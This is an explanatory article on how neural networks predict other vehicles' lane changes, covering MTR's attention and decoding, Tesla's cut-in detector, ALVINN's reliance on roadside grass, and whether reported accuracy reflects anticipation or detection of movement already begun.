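# Explaining how neural networks predict other drivers' manoeuvres, such as lane changes

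## What is a network judging when it says a car is about to change lanes?

Manoeuvre prediction is the part of automated driving that estimates what other road users will do in the next few seconds, such as whether a car in the neighbouring lane will stay there or pull across. The automated car that makes the estimate and acts on it is the ego vehicle. The road user whose move is being predicted is the target vehicle, and the others in the scene are surrounding vehicles. A model that makes these estimates is a predictor, while a planner chooses the ego vehicle's own path. Most recent predictors are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit recorded traffic. Nobody writes down the rule such a network uses to make a prediction, so interpretability research tries to recover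 it in terms a person can understand.

Automated cars need predictions because they share the road with people. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, expect human-driven vehicles to remain the majority for the foreseeable future, and human drivers overtake or change their minds abruptly. At 30 m/s, about 108 km/h, a car covers 90 m in three seconds, so a planner that waited for other drivers to finish their manoeuvres would often react too late. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) likewise says that a useful prediction has to come before the vehicle crosses the lane boundary or has fully entered the new lane. The lane change that matters most to the ego vehicle is the cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the space ahead of it. Tesla's patent filing *Generating ground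 truth for machine learning from time series elements* says that a car with early warning of a cut-in can slow down, adjust its steering, alert the other driver or change lanes itself. False alarms are also a problem, since a car that brakes for every wobble in the next lane is unpleasant to ride in and hard to follow.

### The prediction task

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the task as p(ŝ) = f(o), with time indices that are omitted here. In this formula, o is what the system observed over the last few seconds, ŝ is the future state of the chosen road users over the next few seconds, and f is the model. The output is normally a probability distribution, p, because the same past can lead to several futures. The observations may be lists of positions and speeds, a map of the lanes, camera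 images, or point clouds from a laser scanner. The output may be a set of possible paths or the name of a manoeuvre. PredictionNet, described in NVIDIA's *All the Right Moves*, draws a cloud of probability around each road user's future path.

Lane-change prediction usually has the simplest of these outputs, a choice between three manoeuvres for one target vehicle. Kılınç and colleagues define the correct answer for each frame. It is "left" if the target changes lanes to the left within the next h seconds, "right" if it changes to the right, and "keep" if it does neither. The model receives everything up to the current frame and returns a probability for each of the three. They test values of h, the prediction horizon, from one to six seconds. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) criticises the field for treating surrounding vehicles only as context, since they supply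 evidence about the target but generally get no predictions of their own.

The inputs can be surprisingly few. Kılınç and colleagues use highD, a set of drone recordings of highways in sunny daytime conditions, covering about 45,000 km of driving at 25 frames a second. From each frame they take 28 numbers, which are the target's forward and sideways speed and acceleration (4 numbers), the distance and relative speed of up to eight neighbours (16 numbers), and eight flags that distinguish an empty position from one whose vehicle is far away. They then mostly leave out the two positions directly alongside the target, which did little to separate the three classes. Their model is a statistical filter, not a neural network, but networks are used for the same task with much the same inputs. None of the 28 numbers describes an indicator light or the driver's head, so no model trained on them can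 use either, though a network that works from camera images might.

Under this definition, the correct answer depends only on where the car went, even though researchers speak of lane-change "intention". A driver who decides to overtake but notices a motorcycle and stays in the lane counts as "keep", and one who drifts over the left-hand line while reading a message counts as "left". The network is predicting an event in the next few seconds, and the driver's state of mind matters only as far as it affects how the cars move.

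### A car behind a truck

In an invented scene, the ego vehicle is in the left lane of a motorway where traffic keeps right. The target vehicle is in the right lane, travelling at 30 m/s, 25 m behind a truck doing 24 m/s. It has drifted 0.4 m towards the left line in the last second, and there is a gap in the left lane ahead of the ego vehicle. The network gives a probability of 0.80 for a lane change within 3 seconds.

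The predicted probability has a definite meaning if the model is well calibrated, which Kılınç and colleagues define as agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of a hundred scenes that such a model scores at 0.80, about eighty should end in a lane change within three seconds. A single scene cannot confirm or refute the model's calibration. Good calibration also can't be assumed, since Kılınç and colleagues cite earlier work in which lane-change networks made highly confident predictions that were wrong or that rested on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

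A person asked to justify 0.80 would probably start with the truck. The target is closing on it at 6 m/s and will reach it in a little over four seconds unless one of them changes speed, so the driver must soon brake or overtake, and the gap makes overtaking possible. But the drift alone might produce the same number. At 0.4 m/s sideways, the car will move another 1.2 m in three seconds whether or not the truck is there. Or the network may rely on a pattern nobody had in mind, such as that cars doing 30 m/s in the right lane of the training recordings seldom stayed there long. Any of these would give a good prediction here, but they would give different predictions in other scenes, for example if the truck sped up or if the drift were only the car following a bend.

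### Rules and recordings

An engineer could write a rule for predicting lane changes: if the target car is within 30 m of a slower vehicle, the next lane is free and the car's sideways speed exceeds 0.3 m/s, predict a lane change. When the program gives a false alarm, the engineer can find the condition that triggered it. But the rule won't cover every situation. In their survey *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) note that hand-crafted driving systems generalise poorly to situations their designers did not envision.

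Tesla's cut-in detector is an early example of the other approach. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's director of AI, described it at Tesla's Autonomy Day in April 2019 (transcribed in *post Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*). His team had customers' cars send in data whenever another car moved from a neighbouring lane into the centre one, instead of writing code to check for an indicator light or track sideways movement. Since each recording contains the moment of the cut-in, software can go back and label an earlier image with what happened next, so no person has to annotate it. In Karpathy's example, the label is that this car will cut in front of you in 1.3 seconds. The patent filing describes the same method, pairing a single image with the path that the neighbouring vehicle took.

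Tesla collected about half a million images this way. Training starts from random weights and adjusts every weight slightly at each example to make the right answer a little more probable. Tesla then ran the trained network in customers' cars in what it calls shadow mode, where the network makes predictions but controls nothing, and compared the predictions with what the other cars did. Karpathy showed a false alarm in which a car ahead and to the right was "slightly flirting with the lane line" and never came across. Tesla added both false alarms and missed cut-ins to the training set. It put the detector into service about three months before the talk, once the team was satisfied with the balance between the two kinds of error, though Karpathy gave no figures for that balance. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) also reports that date.

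A car that approached the line without crossing it entered the training data as a case of no cut-in, whatever its driver intended. Karpathy suggested that the network had learned that cars cutting in tend to sit at an angle, that they are moving across, and that "maybe the blinker is on". These are sensible guesses by the person in charge, but the training procedure leaves no record of which cues the network came to depend on. Engineers can't choose the cues directly either; they can only add more labelled examples. Earlier in the same talk, discussing lane markings, Karpathy said that nobody can simply tell a network which parts of an image matter.

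Tesla has since gone further in this direction. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) transcribes an October 2025 talk in which Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, said that one end-to-end network now turns camera images and other sensor data directly into driving actions. Statements about other vehicles have become optional outputs that engineers can request for debugging. Elluswamy showed a Tesla braking at about 4 m/s² while a car ahead spun towards a barrier. He took this as evidence that the network had understood that the car would bounce back into its lane and was not merely changing lanes. He may be right, but a network that brakes for any car at an odd angle would have done the same.

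### Opacity

A model is opaque when people who can inspect every number in it still cannot say why it gave an output. Opacity differs from secrecy because it can remain when people have full access to the model. Suppose the engineers in the truck scene have the whole network. They can print each weight, repeat each multiplication and addition, and get 0.80 again, but they cannot find a weight that shows the truck was the reason. The distance to the truck is one of many inputs. The first layer combines it with the speeds and the drift, and later layers combine the results further. The network also uses the same weights in scenes that have no truck.

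Scientific American's 2016 article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* compares this difficulty with locating a memory in the brain. In it, the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi says the first digit of your phone number is probably stored in a bunch of synapses, close to the other digits. Zablocki and colleagues describe the difficulty more exactly. An explanation is complete if it describes everything the model does, and interpretable if a person can follow it. A printout of all the model's arithmetic is complete but not interpretable.

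The classic case in driving is ALVINN, a network that Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained around 1991 to steer by watching him drive. It would now be called a planner, because it chose its own vehicle's steering and didn't predict what other traffic would do. In the magazine's account, the vehicle suddenly swerved when it came to a bridge, and Pomerleau avoided a crash by grabbing the wheel. He eventually found that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the road's direction, and the bridge had no grass.

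*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes a network that learned to steer by the grass beside the road. Pomerleau trained each network on less than two miles of road, and on one highway stretch the upper left corner of the image contained only grass. The further left the vehicle was, the larger this dark patch became and the more the vehicle needed to steer right, so the patch was a reliable cue as long as there was grass. On 32 test images with a guardrail in that corner, the network's average steering error was more than twice that on the full set of 180. Diagrams of the weights showed strong connections from the upper corners of the image, while the network made little use of the centre and bottom. Adding random noise to the training images, an obvious remedy, made the steering worse because the noise hid the thin lane markings and left the large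 patch of grass as the clearest feature.

Pomerleau concluded that networks "are not just black boxes" and that people can analyse and understand them. He had shown this for his own network, ALVINN, which took in an image of 30 by 32 points and had 30 outputs for steering directions. Between the inputs and outputs were hidden units, the intermediate stages of the calculation. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network* lists five of them, but the network in Pomerleau's diagrams had four. Waibel counts 3,994 weights for a network of that size in his lecture slides, *ALVINN*. A person can look at four pictures of weights printed on a page, but nobody can inspect a network with many millions of weights that way. It is also easier to recognise a bright corner in a picture as grass than a mixture of speeds and distances as "slower truck ahead".

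### Who wants an explanation

Engineers want explanations so they can find misleading cues, such as roadside grass, before a car reaches a place where those cues are missing, such as a bridge. For the truck scene, they would ask whether the network's output of 0.80 falls when the truck is absent, and in which other traffic the network would be wrong. Zablocki and colleagues put certification bodies in the same group as engineers because both need to know a model's limits. Average accuracy on a test set can be high even when a model fails on a whole class of cases.

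A safety driver, the person ready to take over a test vehicle, has perhaps a second or two to react and needs to know what the car expects the target vehicle to do. The reasons for that prediction can mostly wait until after the drive. Passengers also want short explanations. The survey reports user studies in which explanations increased trust more when they came before the car acted than after, and others in which too much information made people anxious.

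Investigators, courts and insurers have weeks to study a crash. They need a detailed and accurate account of the decision, possibly with the training data, because liability may depend on it. When two Tesla crashes raised the question in 2016, MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* described it as hard, "though not impossible", to learn which feature of an image had led a system into error. Zablocki and colleagues give a warning that applies to all of these groups: people who build an explanation after the fact may tune it to persuade its audience rather than to describe what the model did. For example, "Slowing for a car that wants to pass a truck" would satisfy most passengers, even if the network had reacted only to the other car's drift.

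## How does a network arrive at the prediction?

Most recent predictors output several possible paths for the target vehicle, each with a probability, rather than choosing directly between "left", "keep" and "right". An engineer then calculates the probability of a lane change from these paths. In the truck scene, the 0.80 would be a sum that the engineer computes after the network has finished.

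### LSTM classifiers

Earlier networks often did make the three-way choice themselves. Many used long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from the 1990s for data that arrive in sequence. An LSTM processes a track one time step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its memory. At step t the memory becomes

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The values in fₜ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of each old number remains. The list gₜ holds new values computed from the latest position and speed, and iₜ sets how much of them enters the memory. After the last step, a final layer turns the memory into three scores, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities. For the truck scene, a second of steady drift would have built up in the memory by then.

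Surrounding vehicles fit awkwardly into this scheme because they have to enter as extra numbers at every step, in positions the designer fixes in advance, like the eight neighbour positions that Kılınç and colleagues use. LSTMs can also output paths, and Waymo, the robotaxi company, supplied one as a baseline for its Open Motion Dataset. In *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement* (2022), Shi, Jiang and colleagues compared that baseline with their own model, MTR, on predicting two interacting road users together. The minADE, which is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the paths a model proposed, was 1.91 m for the LSTM and 0.92 m for MTR. The two models differ in much besides their architecture, so the gap can't all be attributed to architecture.

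In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a wider change over the same years. Predictors shifted from physics equations to learned models, and from data in formats that people can read, such as trajectories, towards "latent" formats, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning.

### Tracks and lanes as vectors

MTR is a transformer, a network built around an operation called attention. It receives one second of history for every road user and predicts eight seconds ahead. It won Waymo's 2022 Motion Prediction Challenge, and *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025) reports that models based on it took first place in the following years.

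MTR treats each track and each piece of lane as a polyline, a chain of points. According to Shi and colleagues, each point on a vehicle's track includes the vehicle's position, size, heading and velocity, the type of road user and the time step. Each point on the map includes a position, a direction and the type of line. Neither kind of point includes indicator lights. All positions are relative to the target vehicle, so in the truck scene the truck is 25 m ahead of the origin. The map contains the 768 nearest polylines, each covering about 10 m of road.

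A small network applies the same weighted sums to every point of a polyline, then keeps only the largest value of each output across all the points. One more layer turns the result into a token, a list of 256 numbers that represents the whole polyline. The target's track, including its 0.4 m of drift, becomes one token and the truck's track becomes another, but the design doesn't reserve any of the 256 numbers for drift.

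### Attention

Up to this point, the target's token contains nothing about the truck. Attention mixes the tokens:

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

Here i is the token that the layer updates, and j and l run over the tokens it can draw on. The network multiplies each token by learned tables of weights to get three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. The score qᵢ·kⱼ is found by multiplying the query of token i by the key of token j, number by number, and adding the results, so it is large when the two lists match. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists, stops the scores from growing with that length. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights aᵢⱼ sum to 1, so the output zᵢ is a weighted average of the values.

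Suppose the target's token can draw on three others, and the scaled scores are 2 for the truck, 1 for the free left lane and 0 for the target's own lane. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two thirds of what enters the target's token comes from the truck. The network computes the score of 2 using parameters that training adjusted, so nobody chose it directly.

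MTR stacks six layers, each of which runs this calculation several times in parallel with different tables of weights. Each token draws only on its 16 nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues give lane changes as a reason for this restriction, because the relation between two parallel lanes matters for them and attention across the whole map would treat all lanes alike. They measured the effect with mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the paths a model rates most likely match the recording. With 256 map polylines, the restriction raised mAP from 33.0% to 33.7%. With 768, the model ran out of memory when it used attention across the whole map.

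On a motorway, the 16 polylines nearest to the target may all be pieces of lane within about 15 m. The truck, 25 m ahead, would then affect the target's token only through the pieces of lane between them. By the sixth layer, every token combines information from many others, so a large weight on a piece of lane may be due to information about the truck that the lane's token has picked up. This is one reason researchers dispute the use of attention maps as explanations.

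MTR also makes one rough forecast of each road user's path and feeds these forecasts back into the tokens, so the target's prediction can depend on where the truck is expected to be as well as where it was. In tests of models trained on a fifth of the training data, this step raised mAP from 32.3% to 34.4%.

### From 64 paths to one probability

The second half of MTR, the decoder, starts from 64 "intention points" for each type of road user. Shi and colleagues placed these points by applying k-means, a procedure that finds the centres of clusters, to the end points of recorded paths. Each intention point is therefore a typical place to end up after eight seconds. A car that holds 30 m/s travels 240 m in that time. Since the 64 points for vehicles have to cover turns and a range of speeds, they probably do not include a separate point for each motorway lane. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion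 Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) instead tests points generated for each scene.

Each intention point supplies the query for one candidate path. In each of the decoder's six layers, the 64 queries first exchange information through attention. Each query then takes information from the road users' tokens and from the 128 pieces of map closest to its current path. The layer outputs a revised path for each query, and the next layer uses the map pieces closest to that revised path. A path that runs straight ahead in an early layer can therefore bend into the left lane in a later one.

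For every future moment, the output is a sum of 64 bell-shaped distributions:

P(o) = Σₖ pₖ Nₖ(o)

P(o) is the probability density of finding the target at position o. Nₖ is centred where candidate path k places the car, its spread expresses uncertainty, and pₖ is the probability of the whole path. A fixed procedure then reduces the 64 paths to six. It goes through them from most to least probable and discards any that ends within 2.5 m of one it has already kept.

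The six paths for the truck scene might look like this, once an engineer has rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1.

| Path of the target vehicle | Probability | Lane after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls out at steady speed | 0.45 | left |
| Pulls out and accelerates | 0.20 | left |
| Brakes slightly, then pulls out | 0.15 | left |
| Brakes and follows the truck | 0.12 | right |
| Closes up behind the truck | 0.05 | right |
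| Brakes hard | 0.03 | right |

The probability of a lane change within three seconds is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that are in the left lane by then, 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.80. This figure depends on two choices made outside the network, the three-second cutoff and the reduction from 64 paths to six. If the third path crosses the line after 3.1 seconds instead of 2.9, the total drops to 0.65, although the path has hardly moved. If the network had put 0.10 on each of three nearly identical overtaking paths, the procedure would keep one and discard the other two, losing 0.20. Summing over all 64 paths avoids that loss, so two engineers with the same network could report different probabilities for the same scene.

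MTR also predicts each vehicle separately. To forecast a pair, Shi and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the two vehicles' paths, so the forecast can have the target vehicle pulling out while another car accelerates into the same gap. *MTR++* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) connects the queries of several vehicles through attention so that their predicted paths influence one another. It won the 2023 challenge.

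### What training rewards

Training needs a number, the loss, that is lower when the output is better. For one future moment, the main part of MTR's loss, as Shi and colleagues give it, is

L = −log Nₕ(Ŷ) − log pₕ

Ŷ is the target's recorded position, and h is the candidate whose intention point lies closest to the recorded end point. The first term shrinks as the predicted path gets closer to the recorded one and as the spread comes to match the size of the error. The second term shrinks as the probability of that path, pₕ, rises, from 1.61 when pₕ is 0.20 to 0.51 when pₕ is 0.60. Neither term corrects the positions of the other 63 paths, because the recording contains only one of the paths the driver might have taken.

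Details of this rule affect what a network learns. Shi and colleagues trained a variant with only six queries that gave credit to the predicted path closest to the recording, instead of using fixed intention points. On the validation data, the variant had a better average minADE than the standard version (0.52 m against 0.60 m) but a much worse mAP (32% against 42%). They think the standard version has a higher mAP because each of its queries has a fixed meaning, which allows more confident predictions.

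Neither version of the rule depends on why a network predicts a particular path. If a network that depends on the truck and one that depends only on the drift produce the same paths in every recorded scene, they have the same loss, and training cannot favour either. Scenes in which the two would predict different paths are rare. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) say in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* that less interesting behaviour, such as driving straight, dominates their training data. A scene in which a car drifts towards the line just as the truck ahead speeds up will hardly affect the average loss. The usual test scores have the same limitation, since minADE and mAP also compare predicted paths with a recording.

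### The effect of scale

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo studied how such networks change as they grow. Their model treats motion much as a language model treats text. It divides a path into small steps drawn from a fixed vocabulary of "motion tokens" and predicts the next step for eight road users at once, given all their earlier steps and the scene. Training raises the probability it assigns to the recorded steps. The researchers forecast by sampling many possible futures and grouping similar ones. The probability of a lane change would then be the share of samples in which it happens. For example, if the target is in the left lane after three seconds in 51 of 64 futures, the estimate is 0.80.

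Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million weights, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The loss fell along a smooth curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞, where C is the amount of computation used in training, b is negative and L∞ is a minimum that more computation doesn't lower. The best model size grew as C to the power 0.63 and the best number of training examples as C to the power 0.44. Ten times the computation therefore requires about 4.3 times the weights and 2.8 times the examples. For the same amount of training computation, the best motion model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suspect that driving requires less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language does, but they did not test this.

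Prediction errors measured against recordings fell too. The researchers then adapted the models to work as planners, outputting only the ego vehicle's path, and ran them in simulated traffic for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The models failed less often as training computation grew. Earlier studies had often found that good scores against recordings did not carry over to simulated driving. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models of different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale.

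The floor L∞ could come from the unpredictability of traffic itself, from overlapping training examples, or from the limited description of the scene that the models received. The report does not settle which. According to the report, the range of budgets is also too narrow to establish a power law for the driving scores. Still, a company can improve predictions by collecting more data and training larger models, without learning which cues produce them.

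### When the prediction is not an output

MTR outputs an explicit prediction of what the target will do, but an end-to-end model may not. Hwang (2025), in *Waymo's EMMA*, describes a Waymo research model built on Google's Gemini that turns camera video and text route instructions into waypoints for the car's own path. Vanhoucke's slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, show the same arrangement. In this basic form EMMA is a planner, though Hwang says the team extended it to other tasks and to written rationales.

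In the truck scene, such a model might output a path on which the ego vehicle slows slightly. This could reflect a predicted cut-in, or a learned tendency to slow whenever there is a truck in the next lane. Any prediction about the target exists only in the activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. The model outputs no probability, such as 0.80, that could be calibrated or checked against what the other driver did.

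Tesla's end-to-end network produces statements about other vehicles only on request. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design, in which one component fuses camera, laser and radar data and another, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's own path. The components exchange learned lists of numbers as well as explicit representations of objects, and they can all be trained together. Because the full models are too large to run in a car, Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their abilities. It also trains the driving model in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions.

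A diagram in Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), lists "Agent predictions" as an output next to "Driving actions", so an engineer can see what the system predicts for a neighbouring car. But if one decoder produces both outputs from the same internal numbers, the system could predict a cut-in and brake for some other reason.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for fewer and larger models, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. It also warns that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures", and describes a separate layer in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. That layer can stop a dangerous manoeuvre, but it isn't designed to show why the main model expected a neighbouring car to stay in its lane.

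### Where the opacity lies

Size is the most obvious obstacle to understanding these networks, though size alone would not make them opaque. A single table of weights that turns one list of 256 numbers into another has 65,536 entries, about sixteen times as many weights as Waibel counts in the whole of ALVINN, and a transformer contains dozens of such tables. If every number had a label, software could still search millions of them for "slower truck ahead" almost instantly.

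The numbers have no labels, and an individual number usually has no single meaning because the network's representations are distributed. Suppose that two of the 256 numbers in the target's token, A and B, carry information about the truck and the drift. A is the truck signal plus the drift signal, and B is the truck signal minus the drift signal. Neither number stands for either fact, but both facts are fully present, since half of A + B gives the truck signal and half of A − B gives the drift signal. That calculation requires knowing how the signals were mixed. In a trained network, nobody knows that or even which facts were mixed, and researchers use methods such as sparse autoencoders to try to recover both.

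Sharing weights also makes the effects of a change hard to foresee. *Dynamic Intent Queries* reports that scene-specific intention points for vehicles also improved the predictions for pedestrians and cyclists, which did not use the new points directly. The paper calls this surprising, but a likely explanation is that the predictions for all three types of road user depend on many of the same weights.

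The formulas people wrote for MTR specify how to mix tokens and how to compare a predicted path with a recorded one. None of them describes overtaking, as a line in a hand-written program would. The link between slow trucks and lane changes exists only as the combined effect of the weights, and it may not amount to one rule. The network could rely mostly on the truck when traffic is light and mostly on the drift in a queue. Even if every feature were labelled, an engineer would still have to work out how the later layers combine them in each kind of scene.

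## Does the network foresee a lane change or notice one that has begun?

Researchers usually train and test a lane-change predictor against the moment when the target vehicle crosses the lane marking. The car starts to move sideways some seconds earlier, so a network can correctly predict the crossing two seconds ahead just by detecting this movement. That may be enough for safety. In a scenario from *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026), an ego vehicle that only reacted to a merging car braked 0.97 s before the collision and hit it. With a prediction about 2.5 s before the crossing, it started braking about 2.5 s sooner and avoided the crash. But explaining the prediction requires knowing whether the network responded to the movement or to the reason for it.

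### When a lane change begins

Studies define the moment of the lane change differently. *LC-LLM* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the frame in which the recorded lane number changes. *Early Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) uses the moment when the vehicle's centre crosses the lane marking, and *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the moment when the vehicle reaches the marking. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) criticises tests whose last frame can come just before the rear centre of the vehicle reaches the marking. The manoeuvre is nearly half complete by then, so the survey describes the task as closer to late recognition than to anticipation.

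The start of a lane change is harder to define. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) uses NGSIM, a set of camera recordings of American highways. Vehicles changing lanes were partly in both lanes for 4.01 s on average, with a spread of 2.31 s, and the paper suggests that the whole manoeuvre takes 5 to 6 s if preparation is included. According to the paper, the moment the driver decides to change lanes cannot be measured.

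Suppose a lane change takes 5 s and the car's centre crosses the line halfway through, after 2.5 s. If the lanes are 3.75 m wide and the car moves over smoothly, along half a cosine wave, its sideways movement in metres after t seconds is

y(t) = (3.75 / 2) × (1 − cos(πt / 5))

| Time before crossing | Time since the start | Sideways movement | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | not begun | 0 m | 0 m/s |
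| 2.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.09 m | 0.36 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.36 m | 0.69 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.77 m | 0.95 m/s |
| 0 s | 2.5 s | 1.88 m | 1.18 m/s |

Two seconds before the crossing, the car has moved only 9 cm sideways, which a person would hardly notice. But its sideways speed is already 0.36 m/s, and many predictors receive that speed as an input. If the target vehicle in the truck scene follows this curve, it is about one second into the manoeuvre, because it has drifted 0.4 m in the last second.

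The choice of label can change what a test measures. The edge of a car 1.8 m wide touches the line 1.7 s after the car starts to move sideways, which is 0.8 s before its centre crosses. Two seconds before the edge touches, the car has not started to move sideways. A score "at two seconds" could therefore measure anticipation in a study that counts back from the edge touching, but detection in one that counts back from the centre crossing.

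Labels that cover a whole window of time cause a similar problem. *Explainable Online Lane Change Predictions on a Digital Twin* (Wehner, Powlesland and colleagues, 2022) traces the predictions of an LSTM back to its inputs. The network predicts lane changes within the next 2.5 s. In the worked example, the car is already moving over in every frame of that window.

*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* uses a cleaner test, also on NGSIM. It gives the model three seconds of traffic ending 3, 2, 1 or 0 s before the annotated start of the manoeuvre. All the methods it compares do better when the traffic ends closer to the start. The test still depends on where the annotation places the start.

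### Accuracy by time before crossing

Most studies report an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of a model's predictions of a given manoeuvre that are correct, with recall R, the share of real cases it identifies: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The table gives the macro F1, the average of the scores for "left", "keep" and "right", in per cent on the highD recordings. The first three models come from Peng and colleagues, whose LC-LLM is a language model that also generates explanations for its predictions. The last comes from Manzour and colleagues, who use neural networks to link 47 traffic variables in a graph of assumed causes.

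| Time before crossing | LSTM | Transformer | LC-LLM | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 s | 93.1 | 93.8 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
| 1–2 s | 91.3 | 91.7 | 98.9 | 96.0 |
| 2–3 s | 84.9 | 86.2 | 98.1 | 95.4 |
| 3–4 s | 74.0 | 79.0 | 93.0 | 89.3 |
| 4–5 s | – | – | – | 80.9 |

The two studies use different labels and samples, so small differences between the last column and the others mean little. All four models lose accuracy at about the point before the crossing where the worked example has no sideways movement to detect. The LSTM found 83.0% of left lane changes in the last second before the crossing, but only 49.9% between three and four seconds before it. Peng and colleagues say that earlier models are good at detecting lane changes that have already started but need to improve at predicting them in advance.

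Even so, the early scores are far above the roughly 33% that random guessing would give with three equally common classes, so something in the scene before the movement helps to predict it. Part of the advantage may come from the car's lane, because a car in the rightmost lane can't change to the right, which rules out one of the three classes.

Testing on equal classes also makes the task look easier than it is on the road. highD contains 5,600 complete lane changes in 45,000 km of driving. At 30 m/s, about 1.5% of that driving time falls within the four seconds before a change. LC-LLM raised a false alarm in 3.3% of the lane-keeping samples. At that rate, out of 1,000 ordinary frames, it would correctly flag about 15 as preceding a lane change and raise false alarms in about 32.

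Overall accuracy can be high even when a network is much less reliable at predicting lane changes. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) reports 99.1% accuracy on highD at a three-second horizon, but an F1 of only 80.2% for left lane changes. A program that always predicted that drivers would keep their lane would be right about 98.9% of the time. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* reports F1 scores on highD of 91.6% for left changes and 92.2% for right changes at one second, falling to 82.5% and 84.0% at three seconds. On exiD, which was recorded at motorway entries and exits, the three-second scores were 79.2% and 81.5%.

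Claims about how early a model predicts also depend on the scoring rule. *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron* (2020) describes a loose rule from earlier work that counts any alarm as correct if a lane change follows within eight seconds, even if the alarm stops in between. The paper's own rule counts a prediction as correct only if the alarm stays on from a set time until the lane change.

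### Lateral position and speed alone

A useful comparison would be a second model that receives only the target's lateral position and lateral speed and is scored on the same frames. If this model scored as well as the full network two seconds before the crossing, the full network's score at that point would not be evidence that it uses information about the truck.

Even very simple rules do well on the worked example. A rule that raises an alarm when sideways speed exceeds 0.3 m/s would do so 2.1 s before the crossing. A more cautious rule, which raises an alarm when the car would cross within three seconds at its current sideways speed, would do so 1.7 s before. These times come from one idealised curve, and the number of false alarms in real traffic would depend on how much cars wander within their lanes.

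Similarly, in *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (2022), all the methods tested predicted lane changes two seconds ahead with almost no error, using 24 measurements of the target vehicle and its neighbours. The paper calls these predictions "trivial", because high lateral speed or acceleration almost certainly indicates a lane change. At four seconds, a combination of neural networks had errors of 12.2% on moves out to overtake and 20.5% on moves back, compared with 0.5% on lane keeping.

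Peng and colleagues also ran a version of LC-LLM that received only the target's own path over the last two seconds, its speed and its vehicle type. Adding the map, the surrounding vehicles and written reasoning reduced the error in the predicted forward position by 29.6%, but the sideways error by only 10.6%, so the target's own movement was enough to achieve most of the sideways accuracy. But the average includes many frames from shortly before the crossing, and the surrounding traffic could matter more in earlier frames.

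Manzour and colleagues changed one variable at a time in their learned model. Changing lateral speed from "centred" to "moving right" raised the probability of a lane change by 0.50, and changing the time to collision with the vehicle ahead from "diverging fast" to "critical" raised it by 0.45. Their model therefore uses both sideways movement and the traffic ahead. These figures hold only under the model's assumed causal structure, and the researchers do not claim to have established what causes real drivers to change lanes.

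### Cues that come before the movement

A slower vehicle ahead and a gap in the next lane, the two cues in the truck scene, can both be present long before the driver changes lane. A lane that ends is a stronger reason to move, because the driver has to leave it or stop. Even then, the map shows only the point by which the driver must merge, so the exact moment remains uncertain.

The target's forward speed can also change before the car moves sideways. In the NGSIM recordings, drivers sped up by about 1 m/s before changing lanes, which *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics* interprets as preparation for a faster lane.

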